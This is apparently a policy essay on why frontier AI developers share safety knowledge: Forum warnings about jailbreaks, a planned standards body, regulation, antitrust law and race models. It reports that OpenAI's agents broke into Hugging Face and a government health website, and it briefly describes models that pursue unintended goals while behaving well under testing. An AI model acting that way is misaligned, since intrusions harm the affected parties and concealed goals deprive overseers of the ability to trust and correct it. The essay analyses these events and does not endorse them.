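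Then OpenAI has an incident. She should now be about 86% sure that developers are careless, and put the chance that the next developer has an incident at 53%. If Anthropic has one too, she should put the chance for a third developer at 59%. These estimates rise because she has learned something about how all the companies work, not because she has confused them with one another. The first incident raises her estimate by 18 percentage points and the second by only 6, so in this example the first does most of the harm to the other developers' reputations.

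One disclosure can also prompt others. A developer that reads about a rival's accident has good reason to search its own records, and may feel safer admitting a problem once another company has done so. Several disclosures in a short period might mean that the industry has become more dangerous, or only that more people are looking for problems.

Better evidence would come from surveying the same people about each developer before and after an accident at just one of them. Contract renewals would show whether business customers reacted as voters did. Until such data exist, the experiments are the best evidence that people generalise about AI, and the companies' rush to oppose a ban on open-weight models is the clearest sign that they expect politicians to do the same.

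## What do frontier AI developers share, and does the threat of regulation explain it?

Frontier AI developers mostly pass one another warnings and tests, and they publish much of their other safety work. The threat of regulation helps explain their public pledges, but it explains less about their confidential warnings because legislators never see them.

### Warnings between members

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed its voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members can share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Information about threats can include the identity and methods of people trying to break into a model. Capabilities of concern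 include a model's ability to help make biological weapons, attack computer networks or act autonomously.

Frontier AI developers mostly share warnings rather than techniques. A developer that reports a jailbreak tells its competitors what to fix without revealing how it fixed its own model. Reporting a capability may be riskier, because it can reveal how advanced the developer's newest model is.

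By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols", according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The protocols may include safety techniques, but the Forum doesn't describe any. The Forum also used what members shared to write guidance and build test datasets for questions about biology and computer security whose answers could be used for good or harm.

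In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* reported that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member firms. It doesn't specify the improvements, how many warnings members sent, or which members sent them, so one or two companies could be sending nearly all the warnings. Six months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had described the details of how members use the agreement as unclear, and most of those details remain unclear.

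The agreement is also meant to make sharing less risky by letting recipients use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. Arden would hand over its fire test more readily if Coster promised not to use it in advertisements attacking Arden's batteries. But such a promise is hard to check, and Coster's engineers can't forget what they have read.

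The agreement's categories don't include accounts of a member's own accidents. The Forum argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than mandatory reporting does, but its updates don't mention any member describing an accident to the others. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a technical report and let two research non-profits examine limited records for six days, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. Anyone, including competitors, could learn from what was made public.

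Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers do not belong to the Forum. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this. A company that mainly feared somebody else's disaster would want to warn the most careless developer first, whether or not it was a member. The delay may have a practical reason, since the agreement's confidentiality rules and legal protections cover only companies that have signed it. Even so, an exchange limited to six companies that can all offer information in return looks a lot like the one among the steel minimill engineers.

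### What anyone can read

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in August 2025 and published the results, so any other developer could see which faults they had looked for and found. Anthropic has also released Petri, a tool anyone can use to test how models behave.

Developers also publish research on safety techniques, but they choose what to publish. A company can publish many safety papers while keeping secret the methods its customers would pay for.

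Companies share some findings both publicly and privately. Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and OpenAI publishes reports on threats it has detected. Publishing gave each company public credit for its work, and the Forum helped to notify researchers at other companies directly about the jailbreaks and threats.

Other visible safety work doesn't help competitors much. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum director's statement to a congressional hearing, describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which help trusted security specialists use advanced AI to find and fix software flaws. These programmes may protect the public, and they show off the models, but they don't teach rival developers how to make their own models safer.

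### From warnings to a standards body

On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), he cited the airline industry as a precedent and said companies had often tried to help each other on safety. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the three companies were doing.

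The talks seem to have been largely about standards. An OpenAI spokesperson traced them to July, when DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body with federal oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. By late September the three companies planned to launch their own body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Next Web's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which relays a report based on unnamed sources. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its model is FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

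Lehane's comparison with airlines therefore fits the Forum's exchange better than it fits the new plan. Airlines pool the details of their own mistakes, whereas a standards body would mainly tell companies how to test and what to report. The body could still spread safety knowledge if competitors also received the incident reports, but the companies haven't said whether that would happen.

The companies don't seem to have planned a private body to escape a public one. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) describes a draft White House order that would have created a public-private regulator. The order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

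A private body could still soften a later law, whatever its founders wanted, because legislators may adopt its standards or decide those standards are enough. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that the new body would solve the problem, and said companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations to respond to public worry.

### Does sharing follow the threat?

If developers share to head off regulation, they should do more of it when binding rules look likely.

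| Date | What developers did | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Founded the Forum | The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments |
| March 2025 | Signed the Forum's agreement | President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main AI order in January |
| July and August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models | The US Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect |
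| December 2025 to April 2026 | Forum members reported successful sharing, and developers reportedly exchanged information about model copying | Trump ordered challenges to state laws and asked Congress for one light national standard |
| June and July 2026 | Hassabis proposed a standards body | Two members of Congress drafted a federal AI law and introduced the FRONTIER Act |
| September 2026 | OpenAI disclosed the three-company talks | Trump rejected AI guardrails, then signed a voluntary accord with six companies |

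The Forum's founding fits the theory best. It came in the same month that developers made commitments to the White House, including one to set up or join a forum for shared standards.

The signing date of the 2025 agreement is weak evidence of why companies wanted it, because competitors need a long time to arrange an exchange of confidential information. They signed when Washington was losing interest in AI rules, but the Forum says members' experts and lawyers had spent the past year working out the terms, so they started at about the time the European Parliament adopted the AI Act.

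Members' later behavior is more informative. They kept exchanging warnings while Trump was attacking state laws, when companies that shared only to impress Washington could have stopped. This doesn't rule out regulation as a motive, because other governments were still adding rules. California's frontier safety law took effect in January 2026, New York's will follow in January 2027, and Illinois has passed one too. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026.

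These laws don't explain the sharing either, because they require companies to inform regulators or the public, not competitors. The Frontier Model Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a May 2026 government workshop.

The September talks followed both a summer of accidents and a new federal bill, so either could have prompted them. A federal law looked unlikely at the time. Claims Journal gave any proposal a slim chance of passing before the end of the year, and Trump was calling existential fears about AI "a hoax". Companies have little reason to preempt a law that is unlikely to pass, though they may have been thinking about the next Congress.

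In the November elections Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, but neither majority is large enough on its own to override a presidential veto. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. States may move faster than Congress. Democrats won full control of six more state governments, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Republican legislator in Utah plans to bring back a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. If developers mainly want to prevent regulation, we should expect them to do more visible joint safety work in early 2027.

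Australia is the clearest example of one developer's accident leading a government to propose rules for every developer. On 10 November its government released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website, and announced that it would legislate mandatory safety and security protections for every frontier AI company operating there. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include security controls, independent evaluations and rapid incident reports, with significant penalties for companies that don't comply.

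The government has not published a draft law, and might have regulated AI anyway. But if the accident made the rules more likely, Google and Anthropic will bear part of the burden of what OpenAI's agents did. Avoiding such a burden could make it worthwhile to help a competitor.

### Meta's choices

Meta has signed the Forum's agreement, so it has promised to protect what competitors tell it and may send them warnings. But Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and Meta wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

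Meta signed the White House accord of 29 September, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord deals with companies' internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit, it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

A company that opposes binding rules has good reason to sign an accord like this. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, even a weak programme greatly reduced support for regulation if the whole industry joined, and this accord includes most of the best-known American developers. It also doesn't require Meta's competitors to reveal secrets, since a company can improve its own controls without telling anyone how.

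The wish to head off regulation is a much weaker explanation for Meta's part in the Forum. Few voters know that the exchange exists, and nobody outside it can see what Meta contributes. Meta can benefit from warnings about attacks on AI models whatever Congress does.

### Why would a developer ask for a law?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported some regulation, so they don't seem to be trying to avoid all of it. Lehane said OpenAI favoured the framework proposed by Obernolte and Trahan and was also open to a Senate proposal, which, according to InfoCom, would let the commerce secretary put new models through safety tests before release. He has also written that industry standards should "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards. Anthropic endorsed California's frontier safety bill in 2025, before the governor signed it.

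One explanation is that the companies want a single federal law instead of many state ones. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

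The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act contained the safety rules and would have replaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal ones, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

A company that already follows the state laws could accept such a bargain with little extra work. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites lawyers who think the draft's main duties drew on those laws. A developer that has already written a safety plan for California can probably reuse most of it for the federal government, and would no longer have to worry about what other states might add.

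We can test this explanation against Trahan's November outline, which would let states keep stronger laws. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Companies would therefore have more duties and less protection from state laws than under the earlier version, which OpenAI backed. If OpenAI still supports the bill after these changes, escaping state laws is unlikely to be its main reason. Anthropic's support for the California bill already fits this explanation poorly, because that support helped create another state law.

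Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, suspects that the leading laboratories call for stricter safety to protect their lead. He argued in September that these calls could let them set the rules for everyone else. Fixed compliance costs could also favour them. Audits costing every developer $20 million a year would take 4% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 0.05% at one that earns $40 billion.

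However, the bills would mostly spare small companies. The June draft's heaviest duties applied only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the FRONTIER Act covers only those that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which few companies do. Hendrix says the June threshold would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, among others. Such a law could burden Meta and xAI more than OpenAI if those two had to change more to comply, but it would do little to keep out start-ups.

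Gomez's argument applies better to the planned standards body, because its founders would help decide which models count as frontier models and how to test them. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the body could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models.

The companies may also believe that the rules are necessary. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI has said it will do the same. Evaluators with that much access could find things that embarrass or delay a company, so the offer could hurt a company far more than supporting a bill would. A careful developer that sincerely believes in a law also has a selfish reason to want it, because the law would stop less careful competitors from gaining an advantage by skimping on safety.

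Until November, the FRONTIER Act was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI could praise it with little risk of having to obey it. Such support will be riskier under the new Congress, and the companies' detailed requests for amendments will be better evidence of what they want than their speeches.

### The lobbying alternative

A company that wants to stop or weaken a law can lobby against it without giving its competitors anything. Suppose again that a law would cost Arden $5 billion. A $10 million lobbying campaign pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the law by at least 0.2 percentage points. Giving away a technique worth $100 million would have to lower that chance by at least 2 points to be worthwhile for political reasons alone. A confidential warning may cost almost nothing, but it doesn't make the law less likely unless it prevents an accident or legislators hear about it.

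AI companies have spent heavily on politics. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Butler (2025) claims that they put hundreds of millions of dollars into political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections, in 2025 alone. Butler runs a privacy group that opposes the companies on this issue, and he doesn't say which firms paid or how much each gave. By contrast, the Forum allocated a little over $10 million to AI security research and evaluations in the nearly three years to June 2026. That figure excludes the time members' staff spend on sharing, so the gap in effort is probably smaller than the gap in money.

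The lobbying has had mixed results. In 2025 the Senate voted almost unanimously against the ban on state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked him to veto it. Companies that can't win such fights with money have more reason to show that they can be trusted. But they can do that by signing an accord or joining a standards body, neither of which requires them to share valuable techniques with competitors.

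The Forum itself has a policy against lobbying, and at the June hearing Meserole said he would not advocate specific measures. But he recommended that policymakers strengthen existing information-sharing channels instead of creating new ones, and he asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. This may be good advice, but it also suits the Forum's members. They can use a voluntary exchange as an argument against a compulsory one, even if they set it up only to learn about jailbreaks.

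### Credit, recruits and common enemies

Scientific credit and recruiting can explain much of what developers publish, including tests of a competitor's models, which show off the tester's skill. But these motives can't explain why a company would send a confidential jailbreak report to five competitors.

The companies' shared attackers explain those reports better. Meserole told Congress that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents in cyber operations. An attacker who finds a way past OpenAI's safeguards may try the same method on Google's models the next day. OpenAI loses little by warning Google and can hope for a warning in return, even if neither company cares about the industry's reputation or expects a new law.

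Developers also want to stop others from copying their models. In adversarial distillation, a company trains its own model on many of a competitor's outputs without permission. Meserole explains that the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, so hackers and other criminals can misuse it more easily. The copier can also sell a cheaper product. When American developers exchange information about copying, they are protecting their lead over foreign rivals as well as the public, and the commercial motive may well be enough to explain why they share it.

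Congress may encourage this kind of exchange. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. In September a source told Bloomberg that the annual defence bill now included the exemption. The proposal treats Chinese companies as a threat, but some of them also build advanced models, and an accident at one could frighten the public as much as an accident at OpenAI.

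## Where do the two motives fail for frontier AI?

An antitrust exemption would lower the cost of sharing, but AI developers would have other reasons to keep safety knowledge to themselves. In the payoff condition, D × (S + q × R − B) > C, D is the fall in Coster's chance of a disaster, S is the spillover, q × R is the expected cost of new rules, B is the business Arden would win, and C is the cost of sharing. The left side came to $15 million for the battery makers, but several of these terms are probably less favourable for frontier AI.

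### Safety techniques that improve the product

AI developers often can't share a safety technique without also helping rivals improve their products, which raises C. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of which outputs are better. Christiano and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI or DeepMind, described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people to compare short clips of its attempts, so nobody had to define a good backflip in code. The method appealed to safety researchers because an AI system can do harm by pursuing a badly written goal too literally.

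OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it that November.

The researchers had published the method when it had little commercial value, but by March 2023 it was very valuable. In its technical report on GPT-4 that month, OpenAI confirmed that it had used human feedback but withheld the details of the training, citing competition as well as safety.

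Suppose Arden would lose $500 million by giving away a technique like this. With the other figures unchanged, the gift would pay only if D were at least 33 percentage points. That is possible only if Coster's initial chance of a disaster is at least one in three.

The best reply is that commercial value also raises D, because a rival will adopt a technique that improves its product without being persuaded, but may not use a purely protective one. Developers can also share part of what they know. For example, a developer that finds that human feedback makes models flatter their users can warn its competitors without handing over its training data. Some safety work, such as the work on rare catastrophes that Trout describes, has little commercial value.

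### Rivals that spend the safety on speed

D also depends on what Coster does with the shared technique. If the technique makes its products safer, Coster may decide it can skip other precautions and release the products sooner. Taking more risks because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation.

Formal models of technology races help show when this happens. In an early model by Armstrong and co-authors, summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each firm cuts safety to improve its chance of winning, which encourages the others to cut theirs. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe extend the idea in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). They model two competing states but note that technology firms face similar pressures. Each state repeatedly chooses to deploy the most powerful technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Deploying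 the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both.

In one of their examples, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time somebody deploys it, both sides always deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, the side that is behind can hold off deploying it. Above 20%, the leader can hold off too, and the two use only the weaker version if they draw level. A safety advance that lowered that chance from just above 20% to just below 17% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

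Stafford and colleagues also find that once a technology is safe enough, any further safety improvement lowers the total risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they switch to the riskiest version at a lower level of safety, and then have no riskier one to move to. Modeling Cooperation describes a related model in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. In that model, too, added safety lowers risk if a company already pushes performance as far as it can, because the company has no extra speed to gain. A company that has been holding back for safety may cancel out a small improvement by pushing performance further, and only large improvements are sure to help. Modeling Cooperation thinks better safety is highly unlikely to raise the total risk in practice, since an increase depends on restrictive assumptions.

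These models suggest that safety knowledge does the most good when a reckless rival has it, which is also the rival Arden has most reason to help.

In Gan's model, labs respond to more productive safety research by speeding up, which offsets part of the safety gain. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept to their old speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the safety gain. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from observations of any lab.

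If Coster gave back 80% of the gain, D would fall from one percentage point to 0.2, and the gift would be worth $3 million to Arden instead of $15 million. That is less than the $5 million it costs Arden to give away even a test. With an offset in Gan's range, the gift would still be worth $10 million or $11 million, and Arden should share the test. Arden would lose money by sharing it if Coster gave back more than two-thirds of the gain, or less than that if a faster Coster also took some of Arden's customers.

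Firms that are behind may be the most tempted to cut corners on safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A simplified game is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that the rival furthest behind on capability may be the worst one to give knowledge it could use to develop faster.

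Some warnings could also make a race worse by revealing how close it is. A developer that warns its competitors about a dangerous new capability also tells them something about its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are close.

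One remedy is to trade knowledge for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, but when the rewards for being first are high, whether it can prevent a race depends on how far apart the two sides are. Between companies, however, a promise not to develop something is much harder to reconcile with antitrust law than sharing knowledge is. It may be simpler to share information that rivals can't easily use to speed up their own development, such as a warning about a particular jailbreak.

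### Disasters at companies outside the group

Even if every member of the Frontier Model Forum became perfectly safe, xAI or a Chinese developer could still have an accident that frightens the public. That possibility reduces S and q, because a disaster at a member firm does less additional harm if an outsider's disaster has already ruined the industry's reputation and led to a law.

Suppose there is an even chance that an outsider will have a battery fire as bad as Coster's, whatever Arden does. If that happens, a fire at Coster would add no spillover and make no difference to the law. This even chance halves the expected cost to Arden of a disaster at Coster, from $3 billion to $1.5 billion in spillover and regulation. Arden would win the same amount in business from Coster, so preventing the disaster would be worth nothing to Arden.

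Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Sharing a better safeguard with that developer may therefore do little to prevent deliberate misuse, although it could still make the model less likely to cause harm by accident.

Developers can reach outsiders by publishing, which takes little more effort than telling five competitors. A Chinese developer, for example, can already read the jailbreaks Anthropic has published and use its testing tool, Petri. Publishing a flaw that nobody has fixed is too dangerous, but developers can publish most tests and many lessons. The most capable models are likely to produce new kinds of accident first, as when a Forum member's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so an exchange among the leaders is still worth having.

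### Failures that outsiders can't see

Outsiders can punish a firm only for failures they find out about. A chatbot that insults a customer may be in the news the same day, but a model that has learned to pursue goals its developers didn't intend, and behaves well whenever it is being tested, may cause no complaints for years. S, q × R and B are all smaller for a failure like this. If it had a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, preventing it would be worth $1.5 million to Arden instead of $15 million.

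The chemical industry may offer a precedent, since Responsible Care's members did better on accidents than on pollution, which is harder to see.

A developer that searches hard for hidden misalignment and publishes what it finds can look more dangerous than one that never searches. It may also be tempted to train a model until the visible signs of misalignment disappear, without knowing whether the underlying tendency is gone. If it shares that method, its competitors' models will also look safer than they are.

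The nuclear industry is the best counterexample. For decades its operators have accepted confidential inspections, in which inspectors look for faults the public would hear about only if they caused an accident. A firm that takes a future disaster seriously has reason to care about hidden faults that might cause it. But the operators adopted this system only after a partial meltdown, and engineers know far more about how reactors fail than anyone knows about how AI models might fail.

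The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could also make hidden failures easier to see. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight of proposals to slow AI development, Amodei wants the evaluators to report incidents and assess how models behave. A company can admit evaluators without an agreement with its competitors. They would strengthen the reputation motive only if they could tell the public what they found.

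### Losses larger than the company

Arden is worth $100 billion, so that is the most its owners can lose, however many people a disaster kills. The law and economics scholar Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a party has too little reason to prevent harm if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause.

This caps S in the payoff condition. If a disaster at Coster would do $1 trillion of damage and bankrupt Arden, lowering its chance by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to everyone together but only $1 billion to Arden, which is still enough to justify giving away a $100 million technique. If the technique lowers the chance by only 0.05 points, it is worth $500 million to everyone but $50 million to Arden, so Arden will keep it.

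The most extreme disasters might leave no customers to desert the industry and no legislature to regulate it. Arden would lose $100 billion whether the disaster bankrupted it or killed everyone, so profit gives it no more reason to prevent human extinction than to prevent its own bankruptcy. R also drops out of the calculation, because a new law can't hurt a company that no longer exists.

The people who run AI companies would die in a catastrophe too, so founders who worry about large-scale AI risks may well give away a technique that a shareholder would tell them to keep. The commercial stake alone restrains firms less reliably. It sometimes makes the leading firm pause in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the labs in Gan's model race anyway. Compulsory insurance or safety rules that apply before any accident would deal with this problem more directly than reputation can.

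### The cost of admitting a failure

Sharing an account of its own accident can cost a company far more than the information is worth to competitors, which also raises C. If telling Coster about a near miss added a 1% chance of a $2 billion penalty, it would cost Arden an expected $20 million, more than the $15 million it stood to gain.

AI developers have reason to worry about this, because the FTC is investigating several of them and state attorneys general are suing OpenAI. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want the new Congress to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members, also plans to assess the causes of incidents so that Congress can respond. A lawyer at an AI company could reasonably assume that anything an engineer writes to a competitor might come up at a hearing.

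Governments can make it less risky for companies to report honest mistakes by protecting those that do, as they do in aviation. Such protection can also hide negligence from the people it harmed, so it has to exclude deliberate violations and leave victims some way to sue.

Mandatory reporting is another answer. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group that Lau and colleagues mention, has called for both mandatory incident reports and AI liability rules. Liability on its own would discourage companies from volunteering information. But a company that must report an accident to a regulator gives up much less by also telling its competitors.

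### What antitrust law allows

American law already allows competitors to share much safety knowledge. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to the legal news service Mondaq, the statement covered information such as the signatures of known attacks and the measures that stop them, but not prices, customers, output or strategic plans.

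A jailbreak report looks much like a cyber threat report, but a court might treat an agreement on how fast to develop new models like a cartel's cut in production. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would view companies very differently if they agreed to fund safety research together but set their own timetables.

Companies and senators have proposed two different antitrust exemptions. The Banks-Schiff proposal covers only the exchange of information about specified threats. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Lawmakers were still negotiating the bill at the start of December, so the exemption had not become law.

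According to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, some AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. PYMNTS describes Amodei's own request as a narrow waiver, but lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies doubted that even this would be harmless.

The phrase in Koenig's title comes from the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, who said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. If the largest developers could jointly write safety standards that the government then enforced, they might choose standards that smaller companies couldn't afford to meet. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

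Officials have offered reassurance instead. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. A company can also ask the department whether it would object to a planned collaboration. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to work together than the debate over a waiver suggests.

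Most experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Guidance shows companies how the agencies will act, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing for three times their losses. Judges may also refuse to consider safety at all. One of the Chamber's experts thought that a 1978 Supreme Court decision, *National Society of Professional Engineers*, arguably bars courts from excusing a loss of competition because it brings some other benefit. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) favour a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

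The case for a new exemption is fairly weak for threat warnings, which the Forum's members have exchanged since 2025 without one. A narrow exemption might still help by reassuring cautious lawyers. The companies have a better argument for exempting a joint slowdown, because no guidance could protect it from private lawsuits. But the government could limit the pace of development itself, and then the companies would need neither an agreement nor an exemption. A company that wants a slowdown without a government limit would prefer the exemption.

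The signatories of the White House accord will meet regularly to set safety standards, which may itself raise antitrust questions, but Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. So American law is more tolerant of developers sharing knowledge than of their agreeing not to use the added safety to develop faster.

### What developers are most likely to share

| Rank | Safety knowledge | Why a developer would share it | Why it might not |
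|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warnings about jailbreaks and attackers | They cost little, are hard to turn into speed, and raise few antitrust problems | They may reveal a weakness in its own defences |
| 2 | Tests and tools for finding faults | They earn credit, and the rival still has to fix what it finds | The rival may test the developer's own models and publicise the results |
| 3 | Techniques that prevent rare catastrophes | Customers would hardly notice the difference | Attackers may learn from them, and rivals may use the added safety to move faster |
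| 4 | Accounts of its own undisclosed failures | They help others avoid the same mistake | They invite lawsuits and investigations, and outsiders can't punish what they don't know about |
| 5 | Techniques that also improve the product | Rivals would readily adopt them | The developer gives up its lead |

The top and bottom of this ranking are fairly certain, but the order of the third and fourth rows is closer to a guess. Legal protection for incident reports could move a developer's accounts of its own failures above techniques for preventing catastrophes, and a mandatory reporting law might move them even higher. A technique can also fall from third place to fifth if it turns out to help sell products, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did.
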